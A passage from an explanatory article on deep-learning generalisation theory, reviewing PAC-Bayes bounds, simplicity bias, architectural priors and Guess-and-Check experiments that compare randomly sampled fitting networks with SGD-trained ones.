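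Valle Pérez and colleagues compared the bound with the errors of trained networks on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10. They merged each dataset's ten classes into two and used 10,000 training images.

| Dataset | Convolutional network: error | Convolutional network: bound | Fully connected network: error | Fully connected network: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
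| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds and the errors rank the datasets in the same order of difficulty, but the bounds for CIFAR10 are close to chance and guarantee almost nothing. The 13.4% bound implies that the convolutional network's prior gave the MNIST labels a probability of roughly e^−1,400. Guess and Check would never find a fit at that rate, but the probability is still about e^5,500 times that of producing the same labels by coin flips.

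The comparison relies on two approximations. First, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated Z from the Gaussian-process limit. Second, the bound applies to random draws from the posterior, but the errors in the table come from networks trained by gradient methods. They assumed that training picks almost uniformly among the networks that fit the data, which is a separate claim about gradient descent.

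### How many guesses before the right one?

The PAC-Bayes bound requires an estimate of Z for the actual training labels, but a simpler argument requires only p, the prior probability of the function that generated the labels.

Guess and Check finds the correct function after 1/p guesses on average, and it stops there if not earlier, because the correct function always fits the data. It therefore chooses from about 1/p candidates, however many functions the network can compute, and it draws them all without looking at the data. A candidate with an error of at least ε fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any such candidate fits them all is then at most about e^(−εm)/p, which becomes small once m is well above ln(1/p)/ε.

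*Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Berchenko, 2024) proves a result of this kind for random logical formulas. Each formula is a tree of AND and OR gates, with one of n binary variables or its negation at every leaf. Berchenko measures a function's complexity L by the number of gates in the smallest tree that computes it. By an earlier theorem, a large random tree computes the function with probability at least about ¼ · (1/(8n))^L, so Guess and Check needs at most around 4 · (8n)^L attempts. Multiplying the number of attempts by the chance that a bad tree fits all the examples gives a bound on the probability of overfitting. This bound goes to zero if L is at most a constant times the number of examples divided by log n.

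Berchenko gives the example of a million black-and-white images of 784 pixels each and concludes that the correct classifier could need on the order of 350,000 gates. That estimate ignores constants. Using the inequality itself and requiring at least 90% accuracy gives a limit of about 12,000 gates. This limit still allows quite complicated rules, and it doesn't depend on the size of the random trees. But the theorem is about trees of gates, and applying the same argument to neural networks requires a separate estimate of p.

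### Wide networks that contain narrow ones

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues derived such an estimate in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024). They assume that a narrow "teacher" network generated the labels, and that the learner draws weights for a wider "student" network of the same depth until the student fits those labels. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability.

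They first made the counting argument precise. A random fitting network has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples exceeds

[ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

For p = 10^−6, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, this gives 249 examples. They also showed that the share of the posterior held by bad networks falls exponentially as the training set grows. With the same p and ε but 1,000 examples, networks with an error of 10% or more hold at most about one millionth of the posterior for nearly every training set. A training algorithm that generalised badly here would have to be strongly biased towards these networks.

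To estimate p, Buzaglo and colleagues counted how many of the student's weights must take particular values for the student to compute the same function as the teacher. Some of the student's units copy the teacher's units exactly. The weights from the surplus units to these copies must be zero so that the surplus units don't affect them. The weights into the surplus units can take any value, and each one multiplies the number of settings that compute the teacher's function by Q.

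The saving is larger if every unit also has its own scale factor, a number that multiplies its weighted input. Setting a surplus unit's scale factor and bias to zero switches it off, whatever its weights are. Common techniques such as batch normalisation include these scale factors.

A teacher network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 units and one output has 1,131 parameters. A student with 1,000 units in each hidden layer has about 1.1 million. Fixing 12,021 of the student's parameters is enough to reproduce the teacher, or 5,112 if the student has scale factors. If each weight can take four values, the guarantee for 10% error at 95% confidence requires about 167,000 examples without scale factors and 71,000 with them. A classical bound that counts all the student's parameters would require about 15 million.

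The number of examples needed therefore follows the teacher's size closely only if the units have scale factors. For ordinary networks, Buzaglo and colleagues describe this number as very roughly the geometric mean of what the teacher and the student would need separately. Even with scale factors, the number grows in proportion to the student's width.

Nobody knows whether real data has a narrow enough teacher. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small one would have to be for their bound to match the error of standard networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For ResNet18, a convolutional network with about 30% error, the teacher could have one eighth of the student's channels per layer and about 241,000 parameters. For the deeper ResNet50, with 25% error, it could have one twentieth of the channels and about 159,000 parameters. Nobody has found such teachers, and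 standard training might not find them even if they exist. The theorem also assumes that the teacher makes no mistakes, but no known network has zero test error, even on MNIST. A version that allows mistakes needs many more examples, because the number required grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

### Fitting wrong labels

Real training sets contain wrong labels, and a network with zero training error has to reproduce them. In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) worked out how this affects randomly chosen networks that fit the data. Their networks have binary inputs, weights of 0 or 1, units that output 0 or 1, and at least 16 layers. A teacher produces the labels, and noise then flips a fraction ε of them.

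If the flips are independent of the inputs, the expected error of a random fitting network, measured against equally noisy test labels, approaches

2ε(1 − ε)

With 10% noise, the network's limiting error is 18% against noisy test labels, compared with 10% for the teacher. Against clean labels, the network's error is about 10%, the same as the rate of noise in its training data. If the flips can depend arbitrarily on the inputs, the limiting error is at most 1 − 2^(−H(ε)), where H(ε) is the entropy of the noise in bits per label. For 10% noise, H is 0.47 and the bound is about 28%. Researchers call this "tempered" overfitting, because the noise substantially increases the network's error but still leaves it better than guessing.

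The proof constructs a network that fits the noisy data. One part copies the teacher, another memorises which labels the noise flipped, and the last two layers combine their outputs. Memorising the flips takes about m · H(ε) binary weights. A random draw sets each of these correctly with probability 1/2, so Z is at least about 2^(−m·H(ε)). For a large training set, substituting this into the PAC-Bayes bound gives exactly the limit for arbitrary noise.

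Harel and colleagues obtained the same limits for the smallest network that fits the data. At least in this setting, a fitting network drawn at random from a large architecture generalises about as well as the smallest one. However, the theorem requires hidden layers wider than roughly m^(3/4) units and a total number of units that is small compared with m. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that these widths and depths may be impractical for real datasets.

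### Is the explanation circular?

Pakman and colleagues object that volume is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundational explanation. The charge of tautology has some merit, because the average accuracy over the posterior is by definition the expected accuracy of a network drawn at random from those that fit the data. Saying that good networks take up most of the volume therefore only restates the observation that such random networks generalise, without explaining why they do.

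The volume hypothesis fails in some cases, so it is not true by definition. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that in one family of simplified networks, Guess and Check does no better than chance once the networks are wide enough. An explanation can also avoid circularity by deriving the volume from something other than the observed test accuracy. Buzaglo and colleagues derive it from the number of weights that must take particular values, and Berchenko from the number of gates.

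If we start from simplicity bias, as Pakman and colleagues prefer, it explains why good solutions take up a large volume. Simple functions require fewer weights to have specific values, so they have a higher prior probability p, and a function with a higher p needs fewer examples to dominate the posterior. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with computer programs written as strings of C bits, where the computer ignores everything after the first "END" marker. A program of 20 bits, including the marker, has a probability of at least 2^−20 however large C is, because the later bits can take any value. If we instead list every valid program once, without the ignored bits, and choose uniformly from the list, short programs lose their advantage and the number of examples needed depends on C. Both schemes can express the same programs, so the bias towards short programs comes from the larger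 number of strings that encode them in the first scheme.

Simplicity bias explains generalisation only if the correct function is one that the architecture makes simple. This is an assumption about the world, so inspecting the network alone cannot confirm it. Valle Pérez and colleagues state the assumption openly, saying that they expect real problems to be far from random and therefore to have low complexity.

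### When the target is complex

The same mathematics predicts failure if the correct function has a low prior probability. The data then has to do more of the selection.

If the seven-input network's prior gives equal probability to each of 128 levels of complexity, from 0 to 127 bits, and level K contains 2^K equally likely functions, then a target of complexity K has a prior probability of 2^−(K+7). If wrong functions agree with the target only by chance, the target becomes more probable than all the remaining wrong functions combined after about K + 7 examples. A 20-bit target therefore needs about 27 of the 128 possible inputs as examples, which leaves 101 to predict, while a 110-bit target needs about 117, which leaves only 11.

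Experiments broadly support this. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their seven-input network on targets of varying complexity, and its error on unseen inputs rose with the target's Lempel-Ziv score. The network generalised poorly on random targets. On the image datasets, they replaced a growing share of the training labels with random ones, which makes the labelling more complex. The networks still fitted the training data perfectly, but their test error and the PAC-Bayes bound both rose, and the estimated marginal likelihood fell by many orders of magnitude.

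Simplicity can also favour the wrong function when the training data doesn't distinguish it from the right one. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) gives the example of shortcut learning, where a network learns a simple rule that works on the sample data but fails in more general settings. A classifier might recognise cows by the grass behind them. If the shortcut is right on every example from the training source, and its prior probability is 1,000 times that of the intended rule, the posterior favours it by 1,000 to 1 however many examples we add. If the shortcut fails once in every 1,000 examples, the intended rule needs about 6,900 examples to draw level.

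## How does the architecture set the share of good solutions?

A network needs many examples to learn a target that is improbable under its prior. A good architecture must therefore be able to represent the functions people want to learn and also give them high prior probability. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) separates these two requirements. A model's support is the range of datasets to which it gives any probability, and its inductive bias is how it divides probability among them.

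Suppose 20 images each need one of two labels, which allows 2^20 (about a million) labellings. Architecture A gives every labelling the same probability. Architecture B splits half of its probability evenly among 1,000 labellings that follow visible features of the images, and the other half evenly among the rest. Both have full support. If the true labelling is one of the 1,000, Guess and Check needs about 2,000 guesses on average with B and about a million with A. If it isn't, B needs about 2.1 million guesses, twice as many as A. Probabilities add up to 1, so B can make the 1,000 labellings more likely only by making the others less likely, but each of the others loses only about half its probability because the loss is spread over so many.

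Wilson and Izmailov describe two ways a model can fail. A model whose support excludes the truth converges on a wrong solution as data accumulates. A model with wide support but a poor bias may need far too many examples to converge on the truth. Their example of a model with both wide support and a good bias is the convolutional network, which can represent many functions but gives unusually high probability to those that suit images.

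*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) points out that we could in principle use the marginal likelihood to compare fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers, if we could compute it. For convolutional networks, the infinite-width limit gives the whole prior in a usable form.

### Locality, weight sharing and pooling

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. Each unit takes input only from the patch under its filter (locality), and the filter has the same weights at every position (weight sharing). Each filter produces one channel, a map of its responses across the image. Many networks then apply global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions before the final layer. A locally connected network takes input from the same small patches but has separate weights at every position.

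Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, proved that the prior over functions becomes a Gaussian process as the number of channels in every hidden layer grows. Write k_αβ(x, x′) for the average product of a channel's response at position α of image x and its response at position β of image x′. If there are d positions, then apart from constants the kernel is

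without pooling: K(x, x′) = (1/d) · Σ k_αα(x, x′), summed over the d positions

with pooling: K(x, x′) = (1/d²) · Σ k_αβ(x, x′), summed over all d² pairs of positions.

An infinitely wide convolutional network without pooling has exactly the same prior as a locally connected network, which doesn't share weights across positions. Without pooling, the final layer has an independent weight for every position, so products of responses at different positions average to zero. Only the terms that compare the same position in both images remain, and each depends only on same-position terms in the layer below. Weight sharing affects only the terms that compare different positions, so it doesn't change the kernel.

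For example, suppose two images are black except for one white pixel, which is in a different place in each. Suppose also that the network has one convolutional layer, single-pixel filters and no bias terms. Without pooling, K(x, x′) is zero because no position is white in both images, and a random network gives them the same label only half the time. With pooling, the sum includes the pair of white-pixel positions, so K(x, x′) equals K(x, x) and the network's outputs for the two images are identical. Such a network therefore applies what it learns about an object in one place to every other place.

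Novak and colleagues computed the Bayesian predictions of these infinite networks on CIFAR10 and compared them with networks trained by SGD. The table gives the test error of the best model of each kind, counting only trained networks that fitted all the training data.

| Architecture | Infinitely wide Bayesian network | Network trained by SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 41.06% | 45.52% |
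| Convolutional, no pooling | 32.86% | 33.31% with a small learning rate, 24.76% with ReLU units and a large one |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 22.57% | 14.85% |

The middle column involves no gradient descent. Its error falls by 8 points when the network becomes convolutional. This drop must come from locality, since weight sharing has no effect there. Adding pooling lowers the error by another 10 points. The prior alone can therefore produce a gap like the one Zhang and colleagues found between an Inception network and a fully connected one.

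However, these predictions are averages over the whole posterior, and a single random network that fits the training data could do considerably worse. Novak and colleagues also treated the labels as numbers to predict, and could evaluate only one infinite network with pooling on the full dataset. On a smaller subset of CIFAR10, they found that locality isn't always an advantage, because shallow infinite networks with local patches can miss interactions between distant pixels.

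The infinite-width prior doesn't explain everything in the right-hand column. In a comparison of eight-layer networks with matching settings, trained convolutional networks clearly beat trained locally connected ones, although the two designs have the same prior at infinite width. Weight sharing without pooling must therefore help through the finite number of channels, the training algorithm or both. The gain over the infinite network appeared only when ReLU units were combined with a large learning rate, which suggests that the benefit comes from training. But Novak and colleagues did not test finite Bayesian networks, so the cause could still be a better prior at finite width.

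### Activation functions and other components

The activation function (the simple operation that each unit performs on its input) also shapes the prior. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured this in untrained networks with random weights. For networks with two inputs, they evaluated each network's function on a regular grid between −1 and 1 to produce a greyscale picture, then measured the picture's complexity.

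Their main measure breaks the function into waves and takes the average frequency, weighted by the strength f̃(k) of the wave at each frequency k:

C = Σ k · f̃(k) / Σ f̃(k)

Smooth pictures score low, and pictures that look like static score high. A similar measure based on polynomials and a score based on Lempel-Ziv compression gave closely correlated results. The default prior on the weights was uniform over a range commonly used to initialise training, and Gaussian and long-tailed priors led to similar findings.

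| Component | Effect on the complexity of random functions | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units | Low at every depth and weight size tested | Scaling the weights and biases only rescales the output |
| GELU, Swish and SELU units | Low, but rises slightly with depth and weight size | They resemble ReLU but do not scale exactly |
| Tanh, Gaussian and sine units | Rises steeply with depth and weight size | Larger inputs move them into more strongly curved parts of their range |
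| Layer normalisation | Removes the effect of weight size | It resets the activations in each layer to a standard scale |
| Residual connections | Keep it low at every depth | Each layer's input bypasses the layer and joins its output |
| Gating (multiplying activations together) | Raises it, even with ReLU units | Multiplying two waves creates a wave of higher frequency |
| Extra width | None | The contributions of the units average out |

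The bias towards simplicity therefore depends on the components, and with some components random networks favour complex functions instead. With ReLU units, almost all random networks had low complexity. These networks can still represent complex functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights that random sampling is very unlikely to produce.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias towards any frequency. It adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, and its adjustable weights set only the strength and phase of each wave. With random weights, its outputs look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it useless in practice because it has no bias towards any level of complexity.

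Teney and colleagues used this unbiased network to test directly whether architecture determines the share of good solutions. Chiang and colleagues had found that networks with random weights generalise well if they happen to fit the training data. Teney and colleagues reproduced this result with a different loss function, but not when they replaced the ordinary network with the unbiased one. A low training loss was therefore not enough for good generalisation, and the architecture also had to make simple functions common among the networks that fit the data.

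A strong bias towards simplicity can also make good solutions rarer. In another experiment, Teney and colleagues labelled lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15 according to the remainder when each list's sum is divided by M, using M = 10, 7 and 4. A smaller M makes the label change more often as the sum grows. Ordinary ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly in all three cases but generalised only for M = 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three tasks after the researchers adjusted a constant that multiplies the input to each activation function. For Gaussian units, the best value of this constant rose as the task became more complex. Some activation functions failed at every setting, so matching the average complexity of the target isn't enough.

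The same adjustment can affect which of two usable features a network learns. Teney and colleagues placed a coloured band beside images of handwritten digits and made the training labels depend on both the digit and the strength of the colour. A network could fit the labels fairly well with either feature, but the colour required only a simple linear rule. Networks biased towards low complexity relied on the colour, which is a small-scale example of shortcut learning. Accuracy on the digit peaked at an intermediate setting and fell when the bias towards complex functions became too strong.

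The experiments with remainders and coloured bands used gradient descent, so they provide only indirect evidence about volume. Teney and colleagues introduced the multiplying constant to avoid side effects on optimisation, but it also multiplies the gradients that reach the weights, so it could still affect training. To separate the effect of the architecture from that of the starting point, they started gradient descent at a complex solution in an architecture biased towards simplicity. Training did not produce complex solutions, which suggests that the architecture matters more than the initial function.

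Teney and colleagues tested transformers, the architecture behind current language models, using GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI. They gave the untrained model random weights and one random token (a word or part of a word), then had it generate 100 tokens by always choosing the most probable next one. They repeated this 1,000 times for each design and measured the simplicity of the sequences by how well they compressed. The standard design produced relatively simple sequences. ReLU units made them simpler, while SELU, tanh and sine units made them more complex. Adding layers magnified these differences.

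Random transformers tend to produce compressible sequences, which matches the pattern in small networks. Teney and colleagues suggest that a transformer's components balance each other. Attention raises complexity by multiplying internal signals together, while GELU units, layer normalisation and residual connections lower it. But compressible sequences may just be repetitive, and a tendency to produce repetitive sequences does not show that transformers that predict language well occupy a large share of the fitting volume.

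### Weakening the bias with one number

A drawback of comparing architectures is that several properties change at once. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and changed only the prior over weights. They used tanh units and Gaussian weights, with the scale σ_w ranging from 1 to 8. A larger σ_w moves a tanh network into the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

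The limit of very large weights shows how this happens. The tanh function flattens out at −1 and +1, so a unit with large weights outputs little more than the sign of its input. If two inputs to a wide layer of such units have correlation ρ and there are no bias terms, their correlation at the next layer is

ρ′ = (2/π) · arcsin ρ

which is closer to zero than ρ unless ρ is 0, 1 or −1. Two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.9 have correlations of about 0.71, 0.51 and 0.34 after one, two and three layers. After ten layers the correlation is about 0.015, and a random network gives the inputs the same label 50.5% of the time, compared with 86% if there are no hidden layers. The labels of different inputs become almost independent coin flips, and a list of coin flips is usually complex. In ReLU networks without bias terms, by contrast, correlations rise from layer to layer whatever the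 size of the weights.

Mingard and colleagues studied ten-layer networks with seven binary inputs. At σ_w = 1, they found nearly equal total probability at every level of complexity. At σ_w = 8, complex functions had most of the total probability, but the prior still strongly favoured simple functions individually. The simplest functions each had a probability about 10^25 times the average over all 2^128 functions.

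A prior can favour simple functions enormously and still give most of its volume to complex ones, as an idealised calculation shows. Suppose there are 2^K functions at each level of complexity K from 0 to 127 bits, and each has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK). The total probability at level K is then proportional to 2^((1−α)K). If α is 1, functions in the lower half of the complexity range hold half of the probability. If α is 2/3, the simplest function still has about 10^25 times the average probability, but the lower half of the range holds only about one part in 2.6 million. If wrong functions agree with a 20-bit target only by chance, it takes about 58 examples for the target to outweigh them when α is 2/3, compared with 27 when α is 1.

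The group trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. For simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias (σ_w = 8) made far more errors than those with σ_w = 1. The difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex targets. A learner that picked uniformly among all functions that fit the 64 training examples did no better than chance on any target.

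As expected, the networks with σ_w = 1 most often found a function simpler than the target over 1,000 training runs per target, while those with σ_w = 8 typically found more complex ones. In a separate test with 10,000 samples, both groups had the same architecture and the same 100 training examples to fit. The networks with σ_w = 1 found only solutions with complexity scores below about 70, and those with σ_w = 8 found only solutions above about 70.

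Changing σ_w also changes the point from which gradient descent starts, so these results alone don't prove that the prior was responsible. Mingard and colleagues therefore used the prior to predict the outcome of training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its prior probability by the chance that the lowest-error functions at that level fit all the training examples. The result was close to the distribution of complexities that the trained networks found, at both weight scales and for several targets and training set sizes. This is good evidence that the prior caused most of the change, at least for this small problem.

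Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern on images. They trained fully connected tanh networks, 200 units wide, on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR10 images until the networks fitted every training image. Test error rose with σ_w and with the number of layers. They couldn't compute the likelihood for networks of this size, so they sampled the prior instead. Using 20,000 random ten-layer networks, they found that raising σ_w from 1 to 2 greatly increased the probability of functions with densely packed decision boundaries (the places where the label changes). When they replaced 25% or 50% of the MNIST training labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the networks with smaller weights had less of an advantage.

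Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias towards simplicity but couldn't strengthen it much beyond its level at σ_w = 1, so their experiments don't show whether a stronger bias would help on real tasks. They warn that too strong a bias would make complex functions hard to find.

### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

In the tanh experiments, adding layers raised the test error on images. For another family of networks, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that Guess and Check generalises better as depth increases but fails to generalise as width increases.

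The task is to recover an unknown matrix W* from a limited number of measurements, each of which is a weighted sum of its entries. There are fewer measurements than entries, but W* has low rank, meaning that a few independent rows determine all the others. The learner represents its guess as a network of d weight matrices,

W = W_d · σ(W_{d−1} · σ(⋯ σ(W_1)))

where σ is the activation function, applied to each entry. The width k is large enough to allow matrices of any rank, so a network can fit the measurements and still be wrong about everything else. The test error covers only directions at right angles to all the measurements, where the training data gives no direct information.

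A small case shows what the learner has to do. Suppose three of the four entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 3 | ? |

If the matrix has rank one, its second row is a multiple of its first, so the missing entry must be 6. Without a preference for low rank, any number would fit.

The width theorem applies to anti-symmetric activation functions, for which σ(−a) = −σ(a). Examples are tanh, sine and the linear case σ(a) = a. A network counts as fitting if its training loss is below a fixed threshold, and as good if its test loss is below another. With a Gaussian prior whose scale is adjusted for width in the usual way,

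P(good | fits) − P(good) = O(1/√k)

so the difference between drawing a network that fits and drawing one without looking at the data shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the square root of the width. Making the network 100 times wider divides this limit by ten. For other symmetric priors that satisfy mild conditions, the difference also goes to zero, but without a stated rate.

The proof uses the fact that each column of W is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. These inputs don't overlap, so a hidden unit's responses u and v to two of them are independent in the wide limit. With an anti-symmetric activation function, σ(u) and σ(v) both average to zero, so their product does too, and the outputs stay uncorrelated through every layer. (With ReLU units the average product is positive, so this step fails.) The entries of W therefore approach independent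 Gaussian draws. Weighted sums of these entries are also independent when their weight vectors are orthogonal, so fitting the measurements doesn't constrain the rest of the matrix. In the 2 × 2 example, knowing three entries doesn't help predict the fourth.

Gradient descent can succeed where Guess and Check fails. For two-layer linear networks with suitable measurements, an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues guarantees that gradient descent reaches a small test loss with a probability that approaches 1 as width increases. The theorem requires initial weights that become extremely small as the network gets wider, whereas the width theorem keeps the scale of the prior fixed apart from the usual adjustment. Part of gradient descent's advantage could therefore depend on its starting point. But a smaller prior would not make Guess and Check succeed in the wide limit, because it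 would leave the unmeasured parts of the matrix near zero even if their true values are not.

The depth theorem covers a narrower case, in which the network is linear, W* has rank one and norm 1 (the norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and the prior rescales the weights so that their product also has norm 1. If a network is drawn at random from those that fit the training data, the probability that its test loss exceeds a constant multiple of the training threshold is at most of order 1/d, where d is the number of layers, so Guess and Check becomes nearly certain to succeed as depth increases.

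The proof here relies on a property of long products of random matrices. Each matrix stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply until one direction dominates and the product is nearly rank-one. For 5 × 5 Gaussian matrices, a standard formula implies that the product's second-largest stretch shrinks relative to its largest by about 13% per layer. It typically falls to about a quarter of the largest after ten layers and below a thousandth after 50. For 100 × 100 matrices, reaching a quarter takes about 275 layers, so depth has to be large compared with width.

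A prior that favours nearly rank-one matrices helps only if different rank-one matrices give different measurements. If the three known entries in the 2 × 2 example were all zero, the matrix would have rank at most one whatever the fourth entry was. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the measurements approximately preserve the size of every matrix of rank two or less. The difference between two rank-one matrices has rank at most two, so if both fit the measurements, they must be close to each other. Nearly every deep random network that fits the measurements is therefore close to W*.

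In experiments, the researchers recovered 5 × 5 matrices of rank one from 15 measurements, with eight trials per setting. As they increased the width of two-layer networks, the test loss of Guess and Check rose to that of a random draw that ignores the data, while gradient descent from small initial weights did well at every width. When they fixed the width at five and increased the depth up to ten layers, the test loss of Guess and Check fell towards that of gradient descent. The same trends appeared with linear, tanh and leaky ReLU units (which multiply negative inputs by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero), although gradient descent did less well with leaky ReLU. With ordinary ReLU units, Guess and Check needed too many draws to be feasible.

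The width theorem is strong evidence against the claim that good solutions dominate in every overparameterised network. But it fixes the training threshold before letting the width grow, so it doesn't rule out that, at any given width, a strict enough threshold would make Guess and Check generalise. The paper rules this out only under much stricter assumptions. The constants in both theorems are also unspecified, so they don't show how wide or deep a network must be before the effect matters.

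The contrast between width and depth is also less clear-cut than it looks, because only the depth theorem rescales the prior. The target in that theorem also has exactly the rank that a deep prior favours. The theorem doesn't cover rank-two matrices, which would be improbable under the same prior. Sampling experiments on image classifiers have so far given conflicting results about both width and depth.

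In experiments by Teney and colleagues, width also had no effect on the complexity of random functions. This doesn't contradict the width theorem, because their complexity measure describes how smooth a typical random function is, while the theorem concerns whether one part of a function carries information about another. Inputs with no overlap have no neighbours, so smoothness can't help the network predict one column of the matrix from the others.

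### Depth in linear networks with one output

Depth has less effect in linear networks with a single output. *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2022) derives exact formulas for the posterior and marginal likelihood of these networks at any depth and width, and for any number of training examples up to the input dimension.

A linear network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, f(x) = θ · x, however many layers it has. Here θ is the product of all the weight matrices. If there are fewer training examples than input dimensions, the data determines only θ*, the part of θ that lies in the directions covered by the examples. The rest, θ⊥, lies in the directions they don't cover. Under a Gaussian prior, all these uncovered directions are equally likely, so θ⊥ averages to zero and only the distribution of its length remains to be found.

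With no hidden layers, the components of θ are independent, and the data give no information about θ⊥. Hidden layers link the components through shared random factors. For example, if the later layers happen to have large weights, every component of θ tends to be large. A large θ* is then evidence that θ⊥ is large too, but not evidence about the direction of θ⊥.

The strength of this effect depends on depth, width and the amount of data together. When depth and the number of examples are large but much smaller than the width, the posterior depends on a single number, which Hanin and Zlokapa call the effective depth:

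λ = (number of hidden layers × number of training examples) / width

A network with 100 hidden layers and a width of 100,000, trained on 10,000 examples, has λ = 10. With one hidden layer, λ is 0.1. As λ grows, the marginal likelihood rises and the posterior approaches an optimal form, in which the unseen components of θ have the size that the training data makes most likely. A shallow network can reach the same posterior, but only if someone chooses the scale of its prior after looking at the data.

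Hanin and Zlokapa describe this as a principled reason to prefer deep networks. They found that when width is proportional to the number of examples, the marginal likelihood peaks at a depth proportional to width and is exponentially smaller for much shallower networks. But "optimal" here refers to the spread of the predictions. The spread affects a single draw from the posterior, and depth matches it to the data without necessarily making it small. The average prediction is θ* · x at every depth, because θ⊥ always averages to zero. In this model, depth can therefore raise the marginal likelihood exponentially without changing the average prediction.

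## With few training examples, do random fitting networks predict as well as trained ones?

Guess and Check samples directly from the posterior, so the most direct test of the volume hypothesis is to run it on real images and compare it with trained networks. Chiang and colleagues did this for very small training sets and reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that SGD does much better if training starts from suitable weights.

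### The cost of guessing

A function that assigns one of two labels by coin flip matches all n training labels with probability 1/2^n. At that rate, finding a fit takes an average of about 65,000 guesses for 16 examples, 4.3 billion for 32 and 4 × 10^180 for 600. With ten classes the probability is 1/10^n, so even 16 examples would take an average of 10^16 guesses.

Random networks can do worse than coin flips on the smallest training sets, because many of them give every image the same label. If a random network gives two images the same label 80% of the time, it labels both a 0 and a 7 correctly only 10% of the time, compared with 25% for coin flips.

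Random fitting networks can do much better on larger training sets. If they are 83% accurate, the next example removes only about 17% of the fitting volume on average, whereas it would remove half if the labels were coin flips. Guess and Check can therefore handle more examples when the task is easy. In a supplementary experiment, Peleg and Hein ran it on 128 images of the digits 0 and 7, which would take about 3 × 10^38 guesses if the labels were coin flips. They found fits, so the prior must give the correct labelling of these digits a far higher probability than chance. Their main experiments stopped at 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR10.

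### What Chiang and colleagues compared

*Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides of a talk on work by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, describes experiments with training sets of 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10. The network, an early convolutional design called LeNet, had more than 10,000 parameters. Guess and Check drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1.

They compared networks with similar training losses, which first required a way to make the losses comparable. For two classes, let g be the network's output for the correct class minus its output for the wrong one. The usual loss on one example is

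ln(1 + e^(−g))

If g is 0.5, the loss is 0.47. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten raises g to 5 and lowers the loss to 0.007, but doesn't change any predictions. Any ReLU network that gets every training example right can reach an arbitrarily low loss this way. Chiang and colleagues therefore rescaled each layer's weights to a standard size before calculating the loss, for both random and trained networks. They then sorted the networks into narrow bins of normalised loss, such as 0.30 to 0.35, and compared the two groups within each bin.

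Random networks had about the same test accuracy as trained ones in the same loss bin on both datasets. On MNIST they were also much more accurate than linear models. Test accuracy was higher in the bins with lower loss, even though every network had 100% training accuracy.

Comparing the two methods within loss bins hides a large overall difference in accuracy. According to the slides, SGD would do "much much better" without the bins, because most of the networks that Guess and Check finds have higher losses. Suppose both methods average 82% accuracy in a high-loss bin and 96% in a low-loss bin. If 95% of the random networks but only 10% of the trained ones fall in the high-loss bin, the overall average is 82.7% for the random networks and 94.6% for the trained ones. A typical draw from the posterior over all networks with zero training error is a high-loss network, so the overall average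 is the relevant figure for the volume hypothesis in its usual form.

A stricter version of the hypothesis could count a network as fitting only if its normalised loss is below a low threshold. Good networks might then take up most of the remaining volume. But the strict threshold would account for much of this result, and Guess and Check would need many more guesses to find networks that meet it.

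For larger problems, Chiang and colleagues used two other methods that don't calculate gradients. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and Random Greedy Search samples around the best weight setting found so far. With ten classes and 100 to 1,000 training images, they reported accuracy similar to SGD's. This is evidence that networks can generalise without gradients, and Madhow and Wang cite the work when they ask whether theories of generalisation rely too heavily on the details of particular optimisers. But the results are weak evidence about volume, because both methods improve a weight setting step by step and so could have an implicit bias of their own. Chiang acknowledges in slides that these experiments don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

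### A starting point that stops training

Peleg and Hein traced part of the apparent match to SGD's initial weights. With each method, they fitted 2,000 LeNets to the same 16 MNIST images (eight 0s and eight 7s) and tested them on all 2,008 test images of those digits. SGD made 60 passes through the training images in batches of two, at a fixed learning rate and without data augmentation or weight decay.

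| Method | Distribution of random weights | Average test accuracy | Approximate errors on 2,008 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and Check | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 82.8% | 345 |
| SGD | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% | 329 |
| SGD | Standard (Kaiming) | 96.3% | 74 |

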